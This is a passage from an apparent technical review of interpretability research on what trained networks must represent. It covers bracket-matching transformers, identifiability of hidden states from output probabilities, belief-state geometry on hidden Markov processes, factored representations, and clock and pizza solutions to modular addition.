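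The restriction on the first layer strengthens the claim that attention patterns can vary, since a freer first layer would only add more solutions. But it weakens the claim of necessity, because the proof doesn't cover a transformer whose first layer passes on other information, such as positions.

Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version for strings of a fixed length N, in which the remainder from a completed pair is at most proportional to 1/N. It applies only if the gap between the model's loss and the optimal loss is extremely small. With two types of bracket, and opening and closing brackets equally likely, the permitted gap shrinks by a factor of 16 with each extra symbol. For a maximum depth of four, the theorem covers only strings of at least 33 symbols, and at 33 the permitted gap is already below 10⁻³⁹. No practical training run could get that close, so the theorem doesn't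 establish that any real model must be nearly balanced.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out what trained models do. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of four. Every model predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. The patterns also varied between models trained from different random starts. On one 16-symbol string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer in a particular form, the difference fell to 0.24, so trained models don't always vary as much as the theorem allows.

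The models were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then trained models with a penalty for changing their output when completed brackets were put in front of a string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. This is evidence that the condition matters for real models, even though they don't satisfy it exactly.

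The "myopic methods" in the title are those that examine one component at a time. Another of the theorems supports the warning about them: by deleting different weights from a large enough random transformer, one can make two models that compute different functions and still have any one chosen weight matrix in common. That matrix alone can't reveal which function a model computes. (Even with a whole model to examine, researchers may find more than one mechanistic explanation that fits.)

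Later work supports a fairly narrow reading of the warning. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses the attention, the feed-forward step and the output weights together to extract a short program that reproduces the answers of a one-layer transformer trained on brackets nested at most two deep. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports what appears to be the first circuit found for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, but leaves open whether transformers learn algorithms like the ones theorists construct. Brackets have also become a test case for the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses, because the correct depth and the most recent open bracket are known at every position. *Dissociating Decodability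 and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies probes and interventions to models that handle 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep.

### Models with identical probabilities

Nobody can list all the solutions for a large language model, but theorems can establish what some of them have in common. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models give the same probabilities for the next word in every context, and a diversity condition holds, then their last hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map. This is an identifiability result, meaning that the evidence (here, the probabilities) fixes a quantity up to a stated transformation.

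The proof starts from the formula behind the softmax bottleneck, log p(w | x) = u_w · h(x) − c(x). Subtracting the same formula for a second word v removes c(x):

log [p(w | x) / p(v | x)] = (u_w − u_v) · h(x).

In the model with four compass words and two hidden numbers, the weights for east and west are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). The first hidden number is therefore half the logarithm of p(east)/p(west). If east is four times as likely as west, the first hidden number must be about 0.69. Similarly, the second hidden number is half the logarithm of p(north)/p(south). Anyone who knows the output weights can work out the hidden state from the probabilities.

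In general, let L be a matrix with one row for each of d pairs of words, where d is the width of the hidden state and each row is the difference between the two words' output weights. If a second model gives the same probabilities, its matrix L′ for the same pairs and its hidden state h′ satisfy L h(x) = L′ h′(x). When both matrices are invertible, h(x) = L⁻¹L′h′(x), with the same matrix L⁻¹L′ for every text x.

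The diversity condition ensures that suitable pairs of words exist. It fails if the vocabulary contains only "east" and "west", because the second hidden number then has no effect on the probabilities and could take any value. Language models usually have far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the condition is easy to satisfy.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different widths. In their version, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the hidden states that affect the probabilities, and the other parts may differ in any way at all. They also asked which linear properties the models must share. Researchers often find, for example, that the difference between the output weights for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects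 the probabilities, this happens exactly when

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β × log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for some fixed non-zero β and every text x. A fact about the model's geometry is thus equivalent to a fact about its predictions, and every model with the same predictions must share it. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for some linear probes. Suppose a probe on the hidden state for a text can predict how the model would answer if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe relies only on the part that affects the probabilities, an equally good probe exists in every model with the same predictions.

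The linear map in these theorems allows the same freedom as Q does in the two-layer networks. It preserves what a linear probe can read, but it can change distances, angles and similarity matrices, and it can spread the information in one unit across many. The theorems therefore don't imply that two models have matching neurons, or that the same pairs of texts have similar representations in both.

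The premise is also very strong, because in practice separately trained models never agree exactly. Their probabilities would be identical if each model could represent the true distribution of text exactly and training found the best solution for each. But Marconato and colleagues note that a model of fixed width may be unable to represent that distribution. Such a model also gives every string some probability, whereas some strings never occur in real text.

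### Nearly identical probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign almost the same probabilities without having almost linearly related hidden states. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Training a model to predict text minimises a loss of this kind.

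The construction rearranges where a model places its categories. Suppose an image classifier has two hidden numbers and four labels. Model A places cats to the east, dogs to the north, ships to the west and trucks to the south. Its hidden states have length 1, and its output weights have length ρ and point in the same four directions. Model B swaps dogs and ships. Both models give the correct label a high probability for every image, and they differ only in which wrong labels they rate least likely. For a picture of a cat, the label with the lowest probability is "ship" in model A and "dog" in model B.

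If ρ is 3, the KL divergence is about 0.13. If ρ is 10, it is less than 0.0005, because both models give the wrong answers so little probability that their predictions can barely differ. The hidden states don't change with ρ, and no linear map takes model A's to model B's. In model A, the hidden states for cats and ships are opposite, so they add up to zero. A linear map would keep the sum at zero, but in model B they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1).

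In a similar simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output weights from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the linear relationship between the hidden states with mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect relationship and near 0 for none. The correlation stayed at or below 0.001 throughout.

This is consistent with the theorem about identical probabilities. The theorem's proof relies on ratios of probabilities, including those of very unlikely words, and the KL divergence gives such words almost no weight. In a language model, most words are very unlikely in most contexts, so this case isn't rare.

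Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. Their losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their hidden states was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because each hidden state had just two numbers and the models' predictions weren't nearly identical (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). On artificial data, wider networks had more similar hidden states, which suggests that an inductive bias may produce some of the similarity that the loss doesn't guarantee.

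*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. The measure compares the models' centred log-probabilities and counts unlikely answers as much as likely ones. If this distance is small enough, the models' last hidden states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies a small distance only if no answer has a probability below some limit τ, and even then the squared distance can be as much as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the factor is at least 70 million, which makes this bound useless for models of that size.

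Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On artificial data, students that minimised the KL divergence matched their teachers' accuracy of 99.9 per cent, but their hidden states had a correlation of only 0.58 with the teachers'. For students that matched log-probabilities, the correlation was 0.999. On bird images, linear probes could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's hidden states. The same kind of probe did only slightly better than chance (1 in 33) on students trained on the KL divergence, even though those students classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher.

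These results all concern the last hidden state. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends them to earlier layers by assuming that models agree on the output and that the rest of the network neither stretches nor shrinks distances much. Hidden states from separate training runs then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error that grows with the amount of stretching. The copying network shows why the second assumption is necessary. With the smallest weights, the readout preserves all distances and the error is zero. With Q = diag(10, 0.1), the readout shrinks one direction tenfold and stretches the other tenfold, so the bound on the error is large. The assumption is hard to test in a real network, though Nelson and colleagues point to evidence that common training techniques bring networks closer to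 satisfying it.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

Nelson and colleagues distinguish whether training runs agree with each other from whether they agree with the world. Two runs could learn the same hidden states and still fail to separate the factors that produced the data, such as the colour and size of an object in a picture. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers changes with just one such factor. Many hoped that a network could learn a disentangled representation without supervision, meaning from pictures with no labels for the factors.

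Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a learner cannot recover the independent factors behind arbitrary unlabelled data unless it has an inductive bias. Suppose a picture's colour and size are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then A = (colour + size)/√2 and B = (colour − size)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. One program could draw pictures by choosing colour and size at random. Another could choose A and B at random, convert them to colour and size, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner could not tell from the pictures alone which program drew them.

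A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them, even with an unlimited supply. If its representation has one number for colour and one for size, changing A alone changes both numbers, so the representation is entangled with respect to the second program. The theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density, because one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, mix them as above, and convert back.

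Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The random seed and each method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no reliable way to identify those models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on real data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for any structure real data may have, so some models may naturally recover the true factors. This would require the learner's inductive bias to happen to suit the data.

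Nelson and colleagues give an example of a bias that can work, which is to assume that the process turning factors into data roughly preserves distances. This excludes most ways of mixing the factors and leaves little more than rotations. They then use independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for the rotation whose coordinates are most nearly independent. It needs factors that aren't normally distributed, because independent normal factors with equal variance look the same after any rotation, as colour and size do in the example. With this extra step, an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, matched some of the best specialised methods on artificial benchmarks. On microscope images of cells, the same step separated biological differences from technical differences between batches. But no one can confirm the assumption about distances from the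 images alone, because a different set of factors that violates it could have produced exactly the same images.

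## Experiments where the ideal internal state is known

To check whether a network has recovered the true factors behind its data, researchers can train it on sequences from a process they designed. They then calculate an ideal predictor's beliefs after each sequence and look for those beliefs in the network's hidden states.

### Belief updating

A hidden Markov process has a mode that an observer can't see, and it emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the mode. (Textbooks call the modes hidden states, but they are unrelated to the hidden states of a network.) Suppose a process has two modes. In mode 1 it emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and in mode 2 these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol it stays in its mode with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

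An observer who knows these rules starts by giving mode 1 a probability of 0.5. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule raises this to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The machine may then switch, so before the next symbol the probability of mode 1 is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second A raises it to 0.592/0.644, or about 0.92. The observer's probabilities at each point make up the belief state. The order of the symbols matters because the latest symbol is the best evidence of the current mode. The probability of mode 1 is 0.42 after A then B, but 0.58 after B then A.

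Two pasts that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that grouping pasts that share these probabilities gives the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. These groups are the probabilistic counterpart of the Myhill-Nerode classes, and an ideal recurrent predictor has to distinguish them for much the same reason that an automaton has to distinguish those classes.

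With two modes, a belief state is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one mode. The belief-state geometry is the arrangement of all the points that some sequence of symbols can lead to. Each symbol moves every point in the triangle, turning the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. If there are three possible symbols, the first step gives three copies, the second gives three smaller copies inside each of those, and so on, so the result can be a fractal.

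### A fractal in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a fractal in small transformers. The residual stream is the running hidden state to which each layer adds its output. Their main process, Mess3, has three modes and three symbols. It stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 and outputs that mode's symbol with probability 0.85. The network had four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, and it learned only to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten.

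The researchers calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the last layer's hidden state. A plane in the 64-dimensional space reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal was blurred early in training and sharpened gradually, so it wasn't produced by the architecture or the random starting weights alone. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the shape of the target but breaks its connection to the sequences, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

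These controls are convincing evidence that the beliefs are easily read from the network, but they don't establish that the network uses those beliefs. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether it contains a circuit for Bayesian updating.

In a second process, RRXOR, the machine prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who joins midway has to work out which bits are the random ones. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. No single layer of the trained transformer represented all the beliefs well, but a regression on the hidden states of all the layers together recovered them well. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the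 distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next bit.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The error in the recovered beliefs fell smoothly, along with the prediction error. But when one network was trained for ten times longer again, the error in its beliefs stopped falling, rose somewhat and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a slightly different representation and passed close to the ideal one on the way. This is plausible because a transformer of finite size can't compute these beliefs exactly. A simple mathematical model of this idea correctly predicted that the error would level off, but not the size of the changes.

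### How much of this follows from good prediction

A network that predicts ideally must output the correct probabilities. In the two-mode machine, if p is the probability of mode 1 just before a symbol, the probability of A is 0.2 + 0.6p, so the output determines the belief.

It also nearly forces the belief to be linearly readable at the last layer. The softmax formula implies that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of A and B must be linearly readable from the last hidden state. Over the range that p can reach in this process (about 0.13 to 0.87), a linear function of that logarithm approximates p with an error of less than 0.01. A linear probe will therefore recover the belief from any network of this design that predicts well, however the network arrives at its answer.

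For Mess3, the output constrains the last layer less. A linear map from the log-probabilities of the three symbols to beliefs can be exact at the centre and corners of the triangle but wrong elsewhere. For an even split between two modes, the beliefs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the map gives 0.57, 0.57 and −0.14. So the output explains only a bent version of the fractal at the last layer, and any straightening was added by the network.

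Ideal prediction doesn't require linear encoding at earlier layers, or for beliefs that don't affect the next symbol. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but the beliefs are not linearly readable from its hidden states. The linear encoding in the trained network was therefore an empirical finding.

### Networks that can reread their input

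An ideal recurrent predictor must carry the full belief forward, but a transformer can reread its input, so no single position has to hold the belief, as with the running parity. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the belief must be present across the layers at each position.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer transformer adds up the change in belief that each earlier symbol would justify by itself, with older symbols counting for less, instead of updating a belief symbol by symbol. Attention in a single layer reads each earlier symbol separately, so it can't take account of how the symbols combine. After the attention step, the transformer's hidden states on Mess3 formed a different fractal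 from the one that ideal beliefs form.

In the two-mode machine, for example, an A that has just appeared, taken alone, raises the belief in mode 1 by 0.30, from 0.5 to 0.8. An A one step earlier justifies a change of only 0.24, because the machine may have switched modes since. A B has the opposite effect.

| Symbols, oldest first | Ideal belief in mode 1 | 0.5 plus the separate changes |
|---|---|---|
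| A, A | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| B, A | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A, B | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| B, B | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The sums in the last column aren't always probabilities, but they rank the four cases correctly. In the trained transformers, the feed-forward step after attention transformed such sums into close approximations of the ideal beliefs.

This account also predicts that one attention head shouldn't be enough when Mess3 stays in its mode less than a third of the time. In that case, the change in beliefs that a symbol justifies flips sign with each step into the past, and attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and that a second head fixed this.

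Two architectures can also reach the same accuracy with different geometries. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that predict the steps of a random walker on a grid that must reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. In one version, obstacles give three positions the same probabilities for the next step but different futures. Transformers still represented the three positions differently. Their first attention step roughly averaged all the walker's moves so far, giving its average displacement. Three numbers, two for displacement and one for time, accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variance in the hidden states after that attention step.

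Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well. Linear probes could read the same three numbers from them, but the numbers accounted for only part of the variance. The task therefore didn't determine how prominent the walker's position would be.

A different training objective can change what a transformer has to represent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that next-token training gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. It proposes training the network to also predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The paper proves that hidden states trained this way converge towards belief states, which next-token training alone does not guarantee.

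### Five factors and ten dimensions

Real data usually comes from many things changing at once. Suppose two copies of the two-mode machine run side by side, and the observer sees one combined symbol for each pair of outputs. If the observer assigns mode 1 a probability of 0.8 for one machine and 0.74 for the other, the four joint modes have probabilities 0.592, 0.208, 0.148 and 0.052. A joint representation tracks all four, but it varies in only three dimensions because they must add up to 1. A factored representation keeps only 0.8 and 0.74, and multiplying these numbers and their complements gives back all four joint probabilities.

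The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues built processes from five hidden factors, three versions of Mess3 and two of a process called Bloch Walk. No hidden Markov process with finitely many modes can produce Bloch Walk, but a vector of three numbers can serve as the belief. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) had reported finding such vectors in transformers and two kinds of recurrent network.

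Each of the five factors has a three-dimensional state, so the joint state has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, or 242 after normalisation. Normalisation also reduces each factor to two dimensions, so the factored form needs only 5 × 2 = 10. At each step the factors produced five sub-symbols, which the researchers combined into one of 432 tokens. The network received only the token's number, with no indication that the token was made of sub-symbols.

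Shai and colleagues proved that the factored form loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that the belief about each factor can be updated separately once the token is known. They then trained transformers in three regimes.

| Regime | How the factors relate | Is the factored form lossless? | Dimensions holding 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Five separate processes | Yes | 11 |
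| Chain | Each factor's behaviour depends on the sub-symbols of earlier factors | Yes | About 10 |
| Noisy | A random token sometimes replaces the true one | No | About 10 early on, then more as noise increases |

In the independent regime, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the untrained network's hidden states. The number fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11. Ideal joint beliefs would have needed about 135 dimensions. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five factors.

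The factors also ended up in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The researchers found each factor's subspace by varying that factor's sub-symbols and holding the others fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the combined variation took up 12 dimensions, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. The separation began in the vectors the network assigns to individual tokens before any layer processes them.

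The perpendicular arrangement of the subspaces is an empirical finding. Ideal prediction doesn't require it, since linear probes can also read features whose directions are as close as those for "cat" and "happy".

The low dimension is less surprising at the last layer, where Shai and colleagues made their main measurements. With independent factors, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one for each factor. The three factors with three sub-symbols each add at most two dimensions to the log-probabilities, and the two factors with four each add at most three, for a total of at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Computing the output doesn't require the 242-dimensional joint belief. A network could still have carried that belief without using it, but a low dimension was to be expected near the output. The chain's log-probabilities also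 split into one term per factor.

The factoring result also corrects an earlier claim. In 2024, Shai and colleagues thought their findings strongly suggested that a network with the lowest possible loss needs as many dimensions as there are states in the smallest process that can generate the data. The five-factor process has 243 states, but their later theorem shows that ten dimensions can hold everything relevant to prediction.

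### Factoring that costs accuracy

The noisy regime is a better test of whether networks favour factoring, because the factored form loses information there. An observer can't tell whether a token is genuine, and only a genuine token is evidence about the factors. Because it is evidence about all of them at once, the observer's beliefs about different factors become correlated.

For example, suppose the two-machine process replaces half its combined symbols with one drawn at random from the four. If the observer starts with no information and sees "both A", the probability that both machines are in mode 1 becomes 0.445. The probability that each machine separately is in mode 1 is 0.65, and multiplying the two gives 0.4225. A network that keeps just the two separate probabilities can't recover the correct figure.

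Shai and colleagues tested eight noise levels, ranging from no tokens replaced to half of them. At every level, the hidden states collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, the hidden states stayed close to the factored form. With 10 per cent or more, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the networks learned the correlations and their predictions improved. Even with half the tokens replaced, the spread of variance ended up closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

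The factored form can't be a necessary constraint, since the networks abandoned it and predicted better as a result. The task doesn't explain why they adopted it first, so an inductive bias must be responsible. Shai and colleagues attribute the bias to the architecture, but their experiments can't separate the architecture's effects from those of training, because they used the same optimiser throughout, with no penalty on large weights. Gradient descent may learn strong regularities before weak ones, and each factor's own pattern is much stronger than the correlations that noise creates. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that measure inductive bias more directly.

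The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Their main network had hidden states of only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint form, so they tried widths from 48 to 480. The widest network had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint form but still learned the factored form. They also varied the numbers of layers and attention heads from one to four. Lengthening the sequences from 8 tokens to 33 or 101 made no meaningful difference.

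Recurrent networks showed the same tendency more weakly. A simple recurrent network with 32 hidden units used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 used about 16. Even with 256 units, enough for the joint form, the variance was spread more like the factored form. In LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, the variance spread out at smaller network sizes. Regression recovered all five factors in every case, so all the networks had the information but arranged it differently.

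All these dimension counts depend on variance, so they would miss any correlations between factors that a network kept in directions accounting for less than 5 per cent of the variance. The results are therefore strong evidence about the main shape of the hidden states, but weaker evidence about their full contents.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Experiments with artificial symbols don't show whether a network would track a belief when it also has to learn grammar, facts and style. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind English, but Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to text that a language model writes.

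The study, from August 2026, used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, as the teacher. Jerpelea took eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. While the teacher generated text, Jerpelea added one of the eight directions to its hidden states at every token, which slightly changed the words it produced. The hidden variable was the direction in use, and its eight values were arranged in a ring. At each token it kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring values, so each value lasted about 20 tokens on average.

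Jerpelea then trained a student network with 110 million parameters from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. An ideal observer who knows the ring and the teacher's probabilities under each direction can calculate the correct belief at every token. Even this observer picks the true value 76.2 per cent of the time, because each token provides weak evidence.

A linear probe on the student's best layer predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the true value 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Exposure to the altered text mattered, because the probe predicted the beliefs poorly from a control student trained on ordinary text from the same teacher, though it still picked the true value more often than chance.

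Another control student was trained on text that used the same eight directions and stayed in each for the same average time, but could jump from one direction to any of the other seven. On the ring text, its R² was 0.41 and its accuracy was 52 per cent. Most of the fit therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring. A network can recognise a direction from a run of tokens written under it, without knowing how the direction usually changes.

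The remaining gap of 0.08 is evidence that the main student learned something about the changes. Jerpelea checked this by testing both students on only the part of each document before the variable first moved, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Their scores were practically the same, as expected if the gap came from knowledge of the ring. The result supports approximate belief tracking in realistic text, but the fit is far looser than for Mess3.

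Jerpelea also asked whether the eight values lie on a ring inside the student, which is a separate question from whether the student tracks beliefs about them. The average hidden states for the eight values formed a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because the hidden state still carries traces of the previous value just after a move. The previous value is always a neighbour, so these traces alone pull neighbouring averages together. When the averages were taken only before the first move, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

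Jerpelea found a weaker ring with a more targeted search, which looked for the plane in which the eight averages came closest to tracing a circle in the correct order. The circle accounted for 38 per cent of their variance, and the correct order scored highest of all 2,520 possible orders. In both control students, the correct order did no better than average. The ring is probably real but slight, since the average across all orders was already two-sevenths of the variance, or 29 per cent.

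Predicting the next token does not require that ring, and Jerpelea describes the evidence for it as correlational because the study included no interventions. The study also covered only one pattern of changes, one teacher and one set of directions.

Large pretrained models are harder to study because nobody knows the process behind their training text, so there are no ideal beliefs to compare with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches such models for groups of dictionary directions that span a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. According to the paper, a group can also produce this shape because each direction covers a different range of one underlying variable, even if the hidden state encodes no mixture of possibilities. The paper presents its most promising groups as preliminary findings.

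## Experiments that train on one task many times

Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 networks on one hidden Markov process. Other researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks on a single task, varying the random starting weights, size, architecture or optimiser, and looked for what recurs. What recurs is an empirical constraint on networks trained under those settings, not a requirement of the task.

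The choice of what to vary can matter more than the number of runs. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 31. With the Adam optimiser, the networks effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in their first hidden layer, judging by the sizes of the outgoing weights. This number changed little between random starts, so anyone who varied only the start might mistake it for a property of the task. But when the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal strength, the number rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

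### Addition as rotation

This task, called modular addition, has become the standard test case. Hours on a clock follow the same rule, with 12 in place of 31. If each number n is placed on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2, and 2 is the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, which makes 9 the point (0, −1) and 5 the point (−0.87, 0.5). Two identities then add the angles:

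cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here they give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60°. The network can score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the point at 60°. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so it leads by only 0.13.

A second circle, on which each step is 150° instead of 30°, increases the correct answer's lead. On that circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. A circle's frequency is the number of times the point for n goes around it as n runs through all its values, so these two circles have frequencies 1 and 5.

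Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using remainders after division by 113. It quickly learned those pairs but did well on new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. By then it stored the numbers on circles at six frequencies and made significant use of five. The attention and feed-forward layers computed the cosine and sine of the combined angle, and the output layer added up the scores.

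A formula with five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles, and Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other depths, primes and amounts of data. But the task doesn't require circles, since a table of all 12,769 answers would also work. The training examples are also consistent with wrong answers on new pairs, so an inductive bias must explain why the network generalised.

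### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found a different method in very similar networks. When they replaced the learned attention with attention that weights all positions equally, the network averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

In the example with 12 numbers, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at an angle of 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, or 60° again. The midpoint between 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza, after the slices around these lines. It needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons, whereas the clock needs to multiply its inputs.

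The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal. Networks make up for this by using several circles. A typical pizza network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

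Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from uniform to fully learned. Networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched only when more of the attention was learned. Some networks seemed to run both methods at once. The choice of method therefore depends on architectural details unrelated to addition.

However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had clearly circular number vectors, and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used imperfect circles, but the comparison of clocks with pizzas still covers a minority of the successful networks.

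### One method or several

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks don't arise naturally. The researchers examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59. Each neuron's input was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave of the same frequency in *b*. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase (starting point), the inputs to neurons of one frequency depend only on the sum of the two circle points, as in the pizza, and these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive both points separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

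In a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance for the frequency examined, as in a pizza network. Only a network that received the two number vectors side by side had a torus.

| Shape | What it preserves | Distinct values for 59 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | Both numbers and their order | 3,481 |
| Disc | Both numbers but not their order | 1,770 |
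| Circle | The remainder of the sum | 59 |

All three shapes keep the distinctions that the task requires. One of the designs adds the two vectors before doing anything else, so no weights could recover their order, and the loss of order is a result of the design rather than of training. With learned attention the network could have kept the order, so the disc is an empirical finding.

The two papers also measured different things. Zhong and colleagues mainly compared outputs. In their clock network, the correct answer's score depended much less on the distance between a and b. Two networks can have the same disc in one layer but different outputs. The conclusion that clocks don't occur also depends on how closely the neurons fit a sum of two waves, because neurons that fit it exactly can't receive the clock's combined angle.

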